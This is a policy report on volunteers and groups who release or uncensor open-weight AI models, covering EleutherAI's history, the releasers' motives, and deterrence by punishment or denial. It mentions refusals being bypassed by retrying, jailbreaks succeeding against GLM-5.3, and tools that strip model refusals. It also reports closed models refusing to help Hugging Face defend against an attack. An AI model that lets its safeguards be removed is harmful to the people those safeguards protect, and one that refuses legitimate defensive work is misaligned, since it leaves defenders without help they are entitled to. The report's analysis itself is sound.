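# People who release AI models on principle, and whether costs can deter them

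## What it means to release a model, and why one release is enough

Some people and volunteer groups publish AI models because they think the models ought to be public. They train a model, alter one or copy one, and put the result on the internet for anyone to download. The best-known case is EleutherAI, a volunteer group formed in 2020 to build a public counterpart to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered only through its own service. The most active today are people who make "uncensored" models by altering a public model until it no longer refuses requests that its developer trained it to refuse. A person who does any of this on principle rather than for money is a committed releaser.

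Committed releasers are few and have little money compared with AI companies. Governments that want to agree to international limits on AI still have to take them into account, because once someone publishes a model, anyone can make unlimited copies that no one can recall.

### What the weights are

A language model works by doing arithmetic on a very large collection of numbers, which are random before training. During training, a computer runs huge amounts of text through the model, compares its guess at each next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next guess. After weeks or months, the numbers hold whatever the model has learned, and engineers call them its weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, describes weights as the learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture to produce an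 output from a given input. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, and a comparatively short program, the inference code, carries it out.

A model's weights are numbers stored in files. Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8-Max model has 2.4 trillion weights, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). At one byte per weight, that comes to 2.4 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive and takes a little over five hours to send over a gigabit connection. Copying the model doesn't require the rack of expensive processors needed to run it.

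With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the model's files stay on the company's servers, and users send requests through a website or programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer has also published the data and code behind them. Open source in the full sense requires more. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must also let everyone use, study, modify and share the result for any purpose. The data itself may stay private if the developer cannot lawfully share it. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains that the definition is meant to make full reproduction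 possible without mandating it.

Few famous models meet this standard. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples that don't. Neither the European Union nor the Open Source Initiative recognises Meta's Llama 2 as open source, and the developer of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 published its weights and training methods but not its training data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, is among the few developers that publish everything.

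For anyone trying to prevent a release, though, the distinction that matters is between closed and open-weight models. Someone who has only the weights can already run the model, change it and pass it on. The code and data would help them rebuild it from scratch, but very few people could afford to. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) make this point against the analogy with ordinary software in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*. They argue that building a highly capable model takes resources that only a few actors have, so public code does not by itself spread the capability.

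### Why nobody can take a release back

A company that runs a closed model keeps control of it after launch. It can monitor requests, screen them with smaller programs called classifiers, ban users, repair a weak safeguard and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends this control, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the weights, chiefly refusals of harmful requests, and people who hold the weights can often train these out with little effort. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals without any retraining by trying again a few times.

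Hugging Face, the website where most developers post weights, can delete a model's page but not the copies on private machines. A developer can publish a safer successor, but users can ignore it. AISI counts this permanence among the benefits of open weights, because a hospital or a small firm can build on a model that it runs privately and that no provider can alter or discontinue.

A court can't get a model's weights back from thousands of strangers the way it can order a polluter to clean up a river. The threat of a penalty therefore has to prevent the release in the first place. Punishing someone afterwards does nothing about the model already published, though it may make the next person hesitate.

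### Replicators, modifiers and redistributors

Committed releasers differ a great deal in what they need, and so in where anyone could stop them.

A replicator trains a new model to match one that its developer has withheld, as EleutherAI set out to do with GPT-3. This takes a large training run. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A thousand specialised chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need 67 days to perform that many. Epoch's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is about eleven times larger.

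Someone who modifies a model starts from weights that somebody else has published, and so avoids nearly all of that cost. In 2023 the programmer Eric Hartford took the training examples behind a model called WizardLM, deleted those in which the model declined a request, and trained an uncensored version on the rest. For a small model, one good computer or a few rented graphics processors are enough. Small models also keep improving. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the organization's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the most capable models of the day within a year or less. The very largest models need more equipment. @IT describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as too big to run at home realistically, so anyone who wants to alter it has to rent powerful hardware.

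Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and an internet connection can redistribute the model. In 2023, for example, an anonymous person posted Meta's LLaMA weights to a file-sharing network after Meta had given them to approved researchers.

Much of this activity is routine and isn't done on principle. Smith and colleagues describe a growing group of intermediaries who only repackage other people's models, by training them further or compressing them to run on cheaper machines. People who modify models on principle use the same tools and websites.

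### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Deterring people by cost means discouraging an act by making them expect to lose more from it than they gain. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after the act, such as a shop prosecuting thieves. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail or to achieve little, so that it isn't worth trying. A shop can lock its watches in a case, or fit its coats with tags that stain them with ink when a thief pulls the tags off.

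Applied to model releases, punishment means a lawsuit, a fine or a prison sentence for whoever publishes. Denial can mean keeping large numbers of chips away from a replicator, or guarding the file so well that no redistributor gets it. The counterpart of the ink tag that spoils a stolen coat is tamper resistance. This is a measure of how hard it is to restore a published model's missing abilities or remove its safeguards by training it further. If a developer could make a model highly tamper-resistant, uncensoring it would take a lot of work and leave a damaged model.

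Punishment depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out the act. Denial works even on people nobody has identified, but the state has to find something they need and cannot easily get. Denial is therefore easier to use against a replicator, who needs a great many chips, than against a redistributor who already has the file and needs almost nothing else.

### Ten states and one volunteer group

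Suppose ten states agree that none of their developers will publish a model above a certain level of ability, and all ten keep their word. A dozen volunteers, some living in those states and some elsewhere, then train or obtain such a model and post it online. Within a day, people in all ten states can download it, including those the governments most wanted to keep it from. Access to such a model is then about what it would have been with no agreement.

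Pollution works differently from model release. If ten states cut their emissions and a small group refuses, the air is still cleaner by nearly the full amount the ten cut. Economists call a joint effort a weakest-link problem when its least cooperative member determines the result, as the lowest stretch of a dike determines the height of flood it can hold back.

Something similar happened between companies in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders so that they could repair their software first. In September five Anthropic researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also had strong abilities of this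 kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so its judgement of GLM-5.3 calls for some caution. Epoch's own work supports the finding about the model's abilities. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, already published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

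So Anthropic's restraint gave defenders a useful head start of about five months. By Anthropic's account, they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The release also helped defenders. When Hugging Face came under attack in 2026 and asked closed models for help, they refused because of their built-in restrictions, @IT reports, and the company defended itself with one of Z.ai's GLM models.

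The ten-state example also assumes that the volunteers can get hold of a model above the agreed limit. If better models are already public, the volunteers' release changes little, and if they can only get hold of a far weaker model, releasing it doesn't break the limit.

### How far open-weight models trail

What a volunteer release can do therefore depends largely on how far public models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, dated 3 December. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a common index to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public. By this measure, DeepSeek R1 came out 130 days behind and Kimi K3 95. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the strongest open-weight model in December. It was 64 days behind when its weights appeared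 on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, because the lag grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements of general ability give similar results. Epoch found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with about three in October 2025, so by its figures the gap has not been closing. The lag is longer on hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models four to seven months older, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

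These figures may understate how far open models lag behind. Raschka notes that companies may reach a score privately well before they sell a model that has it. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run a test called WeirdML, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers often run open models through outside hosting firms, whose versions may perform worse than the original, which would make private tests overstate the gap. The gap may also be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, estimates a gap of up to nine months for Chinese models, as the United States tightens its rules on renting out advanced chips and American companies get better at stopping rivals from training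 on their models' answers. That is a forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap of 93 days does not yet support it. The measurements so far suggest a gap of three to seven months, with general ability near the bottom of the range and hacking near the top.

None of these figures covers volunteers. The analyst firm RedMonk found, in the study that @IT reports, that the strongest open-weight models come almost entirely from Chinese companies, with a few American exceptions. A volunteer replicator has a fraction of a company's chips and will trail further behind. A modifier's lag is that of the company model they start from, plus the few days or weeks the alteration takes. A redistributor who leaks a closed model has no lag beyond the time it took to get the file.

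While companies keep publishing models a few months behind the frontier, the main thing committed releasers add is the removal of safeguards. If an international agreement barred those companies from publishing strong models, nobody could do so legally, and any further releases would depend on people still willing to make them with whatever weights or chips they could find. Some of these people regard release as good in itself and might accept a heavy penalty for it. Others work anonymously or under false names and may expect never to face one. It is unclear whether penalties can deter either group.

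## EleutherAI and the volunteer groups that followed it

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the model's 175 billion weights or its training text. That July, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a server on Discord, a chat service, for people who wanted to rebuild GPT-3 in public. Leahy told VentureBeat in early 2021 that the project began as "something of a joke" on another server, where he had suggested that somebody should try. The founders first called it LibreAI but soon renamed it EleutherAI, after the ancient Greek word for liberty.

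According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), an account of the group by its own members, EleutherAI had no formal membership. Anyone could join the server, and anyone who considered themselves a member was one. Most of the early participants were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They wanted the public to have a model as capable as GPT-3, partly so that the dangers of such models would not stay hidden inside a company. Boredom also played a part, since EleutherAI's light-hearted history of its first year says that it was the height of the pandemic and the founders had nothing better to do.

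EleutherAI's volunteers worked around their day jobs and held nearly all their discussions in public channels. When they started their largest training run in late 2021, they left its progress page public without announcing it, to see who would notice. An anonymous user of the message board 4chan noticed first.

### Four models on donated chips

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the volunteers collected their own and published it on New Year's Day 2021 with a paper, *The Pile* (2021). The collection holds 825 gibibytes of text (about 886 billion bytes) from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code and web pages.

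EleutherAI's first chips were Google's own AI processors, called TPUs. Leahy already had access to them through a Google programme for researchers, which he had used in an earlier attempt to copy GPT-2. The group trained two models called GPT-Neo on the TPUs, left the finished files on a hard drive for months, and published them on 21 March 2021, to more demand than they expected. A larger model, GPT-J, followed in June after five weeks of training on TPUs. Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2021), wondered who at Google was giving the project its computing power and what they thought of it.

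To train a model closer to GPT-3, the group turned to CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that had begun renting out graphics processors. CoreWeave would supply the chips, and in return the volunteers would thank it prominently, make a smaller version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Neither side paid the other, but CoreWeave got a model it could offer its customers. When CoreWeave (2022) announced the finished GPT-NeoX-20B on 2 February, the model was already on sale through a service called GooseAI. EleutherAI held back the free download until 9 February to thank its donors.

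The table compares the four models with versions of GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. The GPT-3 scores come from OpenAI, and EleutherAI reprinted them on GPT-J's download page.

| Model | Weights published | Size (billions of weights) | LAMBADA score | Nearest GPT-3 version in that list | Chips from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | March 2021 | 1.3 | 57.2% | 63.6% (1.3 billion) | Google |
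| GPT-Neo 2.7B | March 2021 | 2.7 | 62.2% | 67.1% (2.7 billion) | Google |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 | 69.7% | 70.3% (6.7 billion) | Google |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 | 72.0% | 72.5% (13 billion) | CoreWeave |

The full GPT-3 scored 76.2%. Small changes in how people run the test can move scores by about a point, so GPT-J roughly matched the GPT-3 version of its size, while GPT-NeoX-20B fell clearly short of the largest one. The gap was widest on factual knowledge. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report that the model answered 25.9% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, against 40.9% for the largest GPT-3. It did better than similar GPT-3 models at arithmetic, though they warn that this may be because of how many sums the Pile contains.

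### Why the group stopped at 20 billion

GPT-NeoX-20B has about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3, and EleutherAI never trained a larger model. By mid-2021 the volunteers had code that could train a model of 175 billion weights, but they did not have enough chips. They had calculated that training it with Google's donation would take at least two years, and then a worldwide shortage of graphics processors delayed CoreWeave's cluster. "We only had enough compute for one 20B run," Leahy wrote in a reply quoted in InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources 20 Billion Parameter AI Language Model GPT-NeoX-20B*.

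The cluster had 96 of Nvidia's A100 processors, and the training run took 1,830 hours, or 76 days. At the speed that Black and colleagues measured, the same machines would have needed about 320 days to perform the 3.1 × 10²³ operations that went into GPT-3. With a single run, the group had no room for experiments either. It took most of its training settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, and when it found a slip in its code, the run was too far along to restart. (Later small tests suggested that the slip did no harm.)

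EleutherAI then lost several members. Its history of its second year describes a lull from April to July 2022 so long that members wondered whether the group was over. Leahy and Black had started a company, several image-model specialists went to the start-up Stability AI, and Gao and Ben Wang, who had built GPT-J, joined OpenAI. Stella Biderman, who took over as leader, concluded that it was very hard to keep volunteers after teaching them skills that companies paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for.

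By then other organisations were publishing large models. At the end of 2022 GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth-largest among freely available models, and the largest matched GPT-3. EleutherAI had trained models because researchers could not otherwise get them, and it now felt free to study other people's. Its histories attribute this change to chips, jobs and rival releases, and never mention legal pressure. If an international agreement stopped companies from publishing strong models, the group would again have its original reason to train its own.

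### "Safety research needs the weights"

In *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021), EleutherAI called AI safety one of the most important problems, if not the most important, and gave three arguments that publishing a model like GPT-3 would help with it.

One of EleutherAI's reasons for releasing models was that safety researchers need the weights. Future AI powerful enough to transform society might be little more than a much larger version of today's networks, so lessons from current models could carry over. Researchers have to examine a model's weights to learn how it works inside, because sending it questions shows them only its answers. Some abilities appear only in large models, so small public ones were not enough. GPT-3 had been running for about a year without a catastrophe, which the group took as good evidence that models of its size could not end the world. It wanted researchers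 to study large models before they became dangerous.

The claim that researchers would use the weights has held up well. Black and colleagues list studies that earlier public models made possible, including work on how models memorise their training text. In her 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman said that hundreds of researchers had used the group's models.

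The claim about size has less support. EleutherAI offered partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, so that people could study how the model had developed, but by the end of 2022 nobody had made a serious request. That December it published Pythia, a family of smaller models built for this kind of study, the largest with about 12 billion weights. Two papers cited Pythia within a week. For this work, a well-documented set of models seems to have been more useful than one big model.

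GPT-3's first year without a disaster is weaker evidence than the group thought. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and could cut off anyone who misused it, so that year is a poor guide to what would happen once nobody could do that. The argument also depends on models not yet being dangerous. This was much harder to assume by September 2026, when Anthropic's researchers found strong hacking abilities in the open-weight GLM-5.3, and the same reasoning began to favour caution.

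### "Most of the damage was done when the paper appeared"

EleutherAI also argued that withholding GPT-3 protected almost nobody. It claimed, without giving a calculation, that more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published its paper. The paper showed that the method was simple and that a bigger version of a known design would work. Anyone with enough money could now build one, and OpenAI expected a lead of six months at best. If volunteers with donated chips could build such a model, almost anyone could. The group also guessed that the worst 1% of dangerous actors would do over 99% of the harm, and it thought nobody could keep the technology from them.

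*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' case studies of nine models like GPT-3, found that Google's DeepMind had a better model seven months after the GPT-3 paper, close to the lead OpenAI had expected. An equally good model with published weights, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months, and Meta gave the full model only to researchers who applied. The volunteers never built a model of GPT-3's size. EleutherAI was therefore right that rich companies could soon build such a model, but wrong that "just about anyone" could.

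The same research project estimated how much OpenAI's secrecy had slowed its imitators. Had OpenAI published its training code, GPT-NeoX-20B would have arrived about two months sooner, with a 90% range of one to six months. Meta, whose engineers were more numerous and better resourced, would have saved about two weeks. The lack of a ready-made collection of text delayed EleutherAI by about four weeks. OpenAI's published training settings saved the volunteers perhaps two weeks, and full disclosure of such settings saves about 8% of the computing needed to copy a model of this kind. These are one researcher's judgements and the ranges are wide, but even the top of the range for code is only six months. Missing code and data only delayed the volunteers, who stopped because they lacked chips.

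EleutherAI's openness helped others in turn. Meta trained OPT-175B partly on text from the Pile, which may have saved it a week or more. But the project found little sign that published weights sped up the leading developers, who already had better models by the time the public ones came out. Black and colleagues had predicted this, expecting their release mainly to help people with less money and equipment.

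The guess that dangerous people are mostly rich enough to train or obtain a model without help has aged worst. Once a company has published a strong model, they no longer need to be rich. Epoch AI's researchers built their Firefox attacks with a model whose weights Z.ai had released.

### "Security through obscurity is not security"

Security engineers use the phrase "security through obscurity" for a system that is safe only as long as attackers don't know how it works. EleutherAI applied it to withholding language models for fear that they would flood public debate with propaganda. The group argued that cheap troll farms and social networks' recommendation algorithms were already doing that, and that keeping one tool scarce would leave people just as easy to fool. It noted that society had not dealt with faked photographs by banning Photoshop. It also argued that researchers needed the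 models to study the new attacks and develop defences.

Those defences were slow to develop. Biderman told the senators in 2023 that nobody knew how to reliably detect AI-generated text or images, though many products claimed to. She partly blamed secrecy, because outside researchers could not test private tools. She also argued that the filters on commercial models did more to make them look safe than to make them safe.

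The argument is weaker for hacking. Anthropic gave defenders a head start in 2026 so they could repair their software, and each repair is a lasting benefit of the delay. Nobody can repair public opinion in the same way, so a few months' delay would probably achieve much less against propaganda.

Black and colleagues also objected that the companies that wanted to keep large models from the public did not propose to stop using them. They wrote that companies and governments were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm. That may be true of any one individual, but a published model is available to everyone who wants it.

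### The model they would not release

In the same 2021 post, EleutherAI said it would make one exception and keep private "a truly unprecedentedly large model (say one quadrillion parameters)", because no one could know what such a model might be able to do. Taken literally, the exception covers no model that anyone has published. A quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3 and more than 400 times the size of Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8-Max model.

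EleutherAI was willing to publish models of a size already in use, but not to be the first to publish something nobody understood. A group that replicates models almost never faces that choice, because someone else has already built them. Black and colleagues set a similar condition for GPT-NeoX-20B, writing that their case for release "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances", and urged anyone releasing powerful models to think carefully about what, how and when. EleutherAI's members believed strongly in openness, but they also said in advance what would make them stop. They have never had a model that tested that promise.

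### From volunteers to institutions

BigScience, a research workshop coordinated by the company Hugging Face, succeeded where EleutherAI had not. In July 2022 it published BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that it had trained on a French public supercomputer. EleutherAI members, including Biderman, took part. Phang and colleagues note that BigScience planned its work in an invitation-only chat. It released BLOOM under a licence that took the model's potential harms into account. The workshop ended that year and its researchers returned to their own institutions, so by 2025 no organisation was left to train a successor.

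LAION, a German non-profit, started much like EleutherAI, with a public Discord server, and became known for its huge collections of captioned images. In 2023 LAION, EleutherAI and the Canadian institute Mila shared a grant of time on the US government's largest supercomputer. In 2025 LAION was still publishing free tools, including a set for recognising emotions in faces and voices.

Nous Research began as an online group of volunteers who improved other people's models, and is now a company. In April 2025 it raised $50 million in a round led by the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm. That August it published Hermes 4, whose largest version has 405 billion weights and builds on Meta's Llama. Nous trained the models to refuse few requests. Prime Intellect began as a venture-backed start-up and is best known for training models on computers spread across the internet. Its INTELLECT-3, from November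 2025, started from a model that Z.ai had published. Both companies have more money than EleutherAI had in 2021, yet for these models they worked as modifiers rather than replicators.

EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023, funded by donations and grants. By its own count, it now has 15 full- and part-time staff, plus a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators. In June 2025 it published the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. In 2026 it was running a mentoring programme for new researchers and working on safeguards that still work after further training of a published model. Its models have passed 100 million downloads.

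An institute has staff to pay, donors to keep and directors whose names are on file, so a government has something to threaten. Biderman told the senators that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to be more open about its work but was held back by unclear copyright law. She was arguing for a change in that law, so she had a reason to stress the point. Still, her account suggests that organisations with something to lose do weigh legal risk, at least over their training data.

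The volunteers of 2021 could also have been penalized individually. Seventeen of them signed the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, and many had careers to protect. But the group had no legal existence, no payroll and no chips of its own. It relied on a chat server and computing time borrowed from other companies, so a court that fined EleutherAI in 2021 would have had little to collect.

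## Why people release or redistribute models on principle

Even a fine that a court could collect would deter only people who mind paying it more than they value the release, and committed releasers value it for different reasons. Some think users have a right to control the software they run, and some fear that a few companies will end up with all the power. Others enjoy the work and like the admiration it brings. Many have several motives at once. Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, the essay in which he explained his altered versions of WizardLM, wanted programmers to publish such models "for science and freedom and composability and sexy stories and the lulz". (The last is internet slang for a laugh.)

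### The right to run software for any purpose

Many people who release models take their idea of freedom from the free software movement. The programmer Richard Stallman started the Free Software Foundation after he was unable to repair his printer because he couldn't edit its proprietary software, according to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022). The movement holds that anyone may run a program for any purpose, a principle it calls Freedom 0. Programmers apply this principle through licences. The GNU General Public License, for example, lets anyone use and change a program, but requires people who publish a changed version to do so on the same terms. By choosing it, an author deliberately gives up control over what others do with the program.

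*Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when people who hold this principle dislike some of the uses. It draws on interviews with eleven members of a volunteer project that makes software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's face replaces another's. The researchers chose the project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics. Its leaders oppose pornography made without the subject's consent, and they ban anyone who asks for help making it. But they had released the program under the GNU licence and felt they could not restrict how people used it. "There are no restrictions on it," one leader said. "And we can't do anything about that."

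The leaders discussed adding a filter to block pornographic images and a watermark to identify videos as fake. They decided against both because anyone could remove them from public code, and because they expected users to switch to a copy whose owners had no rules. One leader could tell from crash reports that some people were using the program for pornography, but he ignored this because the reports helped him improve the program. Widder and colleagues point out that a leader who complained of having no control had helped choose the licence.

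The leaders did respond to pressure from the websites they depended on. After the media linked the project to non-consensual pornography, Google dropped it from search results, and GitHub, which hosts its code, put it behind a login page. The leaders then published a statement of acceptable uses, adopted a code of conduct and worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from the project's discussion pages, but the software stayed free to download. Eleven people from one project with a public stand on ethics can't represent everyone who makes such software, and the leaders complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornography site.

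### Fear of concentrated power

Other people want public models because they distrust whoever would control the private ones. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded fast.ai, which teaches machine learning for free, argues this at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was replying to a proposal for government standards and licences for the most advanced models.

Howard argues that a model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A government that wants to rule out misuse therefore has to keep the public away from the model itself and let them use it only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The company's own staff would still have the full model, which is far more powerful. If AI becomes as dangerous as the regulators fear, Howard argues, society could not survive that difference in power. Everyone who wanted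 to compete would try to steal a model or spend the roughly $100 million he thought it would cost to train one, and the technology would end up belonging to the rich and the unscrupulous.

Howard proposes regulating harmful uses and publishing the models, so that the well-meaning majority can defend everyone against the few people who mean harm. This works only if defenders can keep up with attackers. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since Z.ai's GLM models proved useful for both attack and defence. Public access would not protect people from a weapon that one person could use before anyone else had built a defence.

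Much of Howard's case is against rules that let some people have models that others may not. An agreement that stopped everyone, including companies, from building models above some limit would avoid that objection, because nobody would have such a model. He would probably still object to the enforcement, which he thought would require surveillance of all the world's computers and the bombing of data centres. But he also wrote that nobody knows what AI will make possible and that policy should change as people learn more, so an argument might persuade him.

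Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a free program that automatically removes a model's refusals. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, he objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate that I do not want to work in". He says that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, it "will lock in power structure forever". Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by the method that Heretic automates, up from about 600 in 2024.

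Weidmann is already working to keep Heretic available in case sites such as Hugging Face take the altered models down. Someone who shares his view would probably see a takedown as another case of a few companies deciding what everyone else may run. For the same reason, a threat from a government or an AI company could strengthen their motive to release or redistribute models.

### "It's my computer"

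Hartford writes that OpenAI's training is "actually pretty good" for general purposes, and that a popular chatbot should decline to explain how to make a bomb. But he objects to one company's choices ending up in everybody's models. Developers trained many early open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers, so the models picked up its refusals, along with what he considers a liberal American outlook.

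"Every demographic and interest group deserves their model," he writes, naming Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims. He argues that programmers should start from a model with no built-in values so that each group can add its own, which he calls "composability". He also says that refusals get in the way of lawful work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it.

He also appeals to ownership, writing "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He sees no reason why a model on his own machine should argue with him, when his toaster toasts whenever he wants. He tells readers that they are responsible for what they do with an uncensored model, as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter.

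Owning a computer is a good reason to be allowed to alter a model at home, but it doesn't justify giving the altered model to strangers. To defend sharing it, Hartford needs his argument about choice. A company could answer part of that argument by letting adults adjust how a model behaves, or by training it to refuse less, as Nous Research did with Hermes 4. People who want only a gory novel or erotic role-play, which Hartford defends as a legitimate use, could then get it without an uncensored model.

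Pluralism also motivates developers who do not object to safeguards. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects, several of which wanted models that worked well in neglected languages. A developer at SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai bank, said that his head of AI strategy wanted a model "very open and useful to all Thai people". A member of Masakhane, a volunteer network in Africa, said that African researchers had to pay for datasets collected on their own continent, so the group made its own.

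Several of these projects adapt models that large companies have already published. The Polish group SpeakLeash started from a model by the French company Mistral, and the government-backed AI Singapore used models from Meta and Google. An international limit set above the level of today's public models would let them continue this work, though they would miss later improvements.

### Open science and public money

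Some developers publish because they think science requires it. Linåker and colleagues report that the German-led project OpenGPT-X, like EleutherAI, set out to recreate GPT-3 in the open. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group said DeepSeek's R1 had prompted his laboratory to reproduce the result and share everything needed to reproduce it, including the kind of training data that DeepSeek had withheld.

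Publishing training text can also help the developer. Outside researchers found that some odd pieces of text made language models fail in strange but repeatable ways, at least partly because those pieces appeared too rarely in training. This cause is much easier to check when a model's training text is public. A developer at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training text, told the interviewers that the finding had led his team to improve its models.

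Developers who work with public money also feel they owe the public the result. OpenGPT-X trained its model Teuken-7B on 800,000 hours of taxpayer-funded processor time, and a developer at the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS said that "it is good to give something back to the public". The National Library of Norway publishes whatever it legally can.

Linåker and colleagues looked for established projects among the most downloaded models and left out hobby-level ones, so their interviews are more informative about institutions than about people who make uncensored models at home. The institutions' motive may also be the easiest to satisfy without public release. Researchers need to examine weights, but they don't need everyone to have them. Giving vetted scientists access to stronger models would serve much of the purpose. That would suit a well-known university better than an amateur,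 though, and many open-science advocates want anyone to be able to check a result.

### "This genie's out of the bottle"

People who release models often also believe that somebody else would publish the model anyway. One member of the deepfake project told Widder and colleagues that this kind of software "was going to come about whether or not I participated". Another said that the genie was out of the bottle, and others predicted that a ban would only drive the software underground. Hartford calls uncensored models inevitable, and Howard thinks it is impossible to stop people from copying weights. This belief makes a release feel harmless, though it isn't itself a reason to release a model.

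The belief's accuracy depends on the release. The deepfake programmers were largely right, because several rival programs already did the same job. Someone who uploads another copy of a popular model also changes almost nothing. But a replicator who holds this belief may well be wrong, as EleutherAI's failure to reach the size of GPT-3 suggests. Even if a model will eventually come out anyway, the timing matters, because a few months' delay can give defenders time to repair their software.

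People who believe a model will be released anyway have less reason to make a sacrifice, since a volunteer who risks prison to publish it a week early achieves very little. A threat could therefore work better on them than on people who think the outcome depends on their own release.

Some supporters of open models see release as a way to defeat regulation. Members of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open-weight models on their own machines, said companies were "preemptively making any legislation against AI a lot harder". They reasoned that "enforcement becomes pointless" once the weights are public. Someone who thinks this way has a reason to release models sooner if a ban seems likely.

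### What members of r/LocalLLaMA want

The forum comments come from a study by Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts into topics, then selected the most-discussed posts on the topics relevant to their questions. One researcher then read and coded 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

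Members disagreed about what makes a model open. Lee and colleagues call one group purists because they hold to a strict definition of open source. Some purists want the weights, code and training data, so that anyone could rebuild the model. Others apply traditional software licences literally and would accept a system as open source if its code were public, even without the weights. The group they call pragmatists cares about what people can do with a release. One member called the source of a language model "economically useless", since almost nobody can afford to retrain one. Pragmatists were grateful to Meta for releasing weights, even under a restrictive licence.

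Neither position requires anyone to publish a dangerous model. Purists are arguing over what deserves the name, and pragmatists would at first lose little from a limit set above the models they already use. But members had little patience with worries about misuse. They called the safety filters on commercial models paternalistic, and compared limiting a model for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". They thought there would be bad actors whether or not models were public, and they expected a black market of less trustworthy files if trusted sites had to remove models.

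Lee and colleagues don't report how many members held each view, and the busiest threads may attract the strongest opinions. They also studied people who adopt models more than people who release them. Many members had practical reasons for running a model at home. One used language models in therapy and had to protect patients' privacy. Another calculated that a job of 8 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 for the cheapest online service.

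Some adopters go on to release models themselves. One member published a model called WizardVicunaLM but couldn't afford to train larger versions, so others donated computing power, trained them and shared the results. Members also thanked people for useful contributions, which may encourage more of them.

### Curiosity, skill and standing

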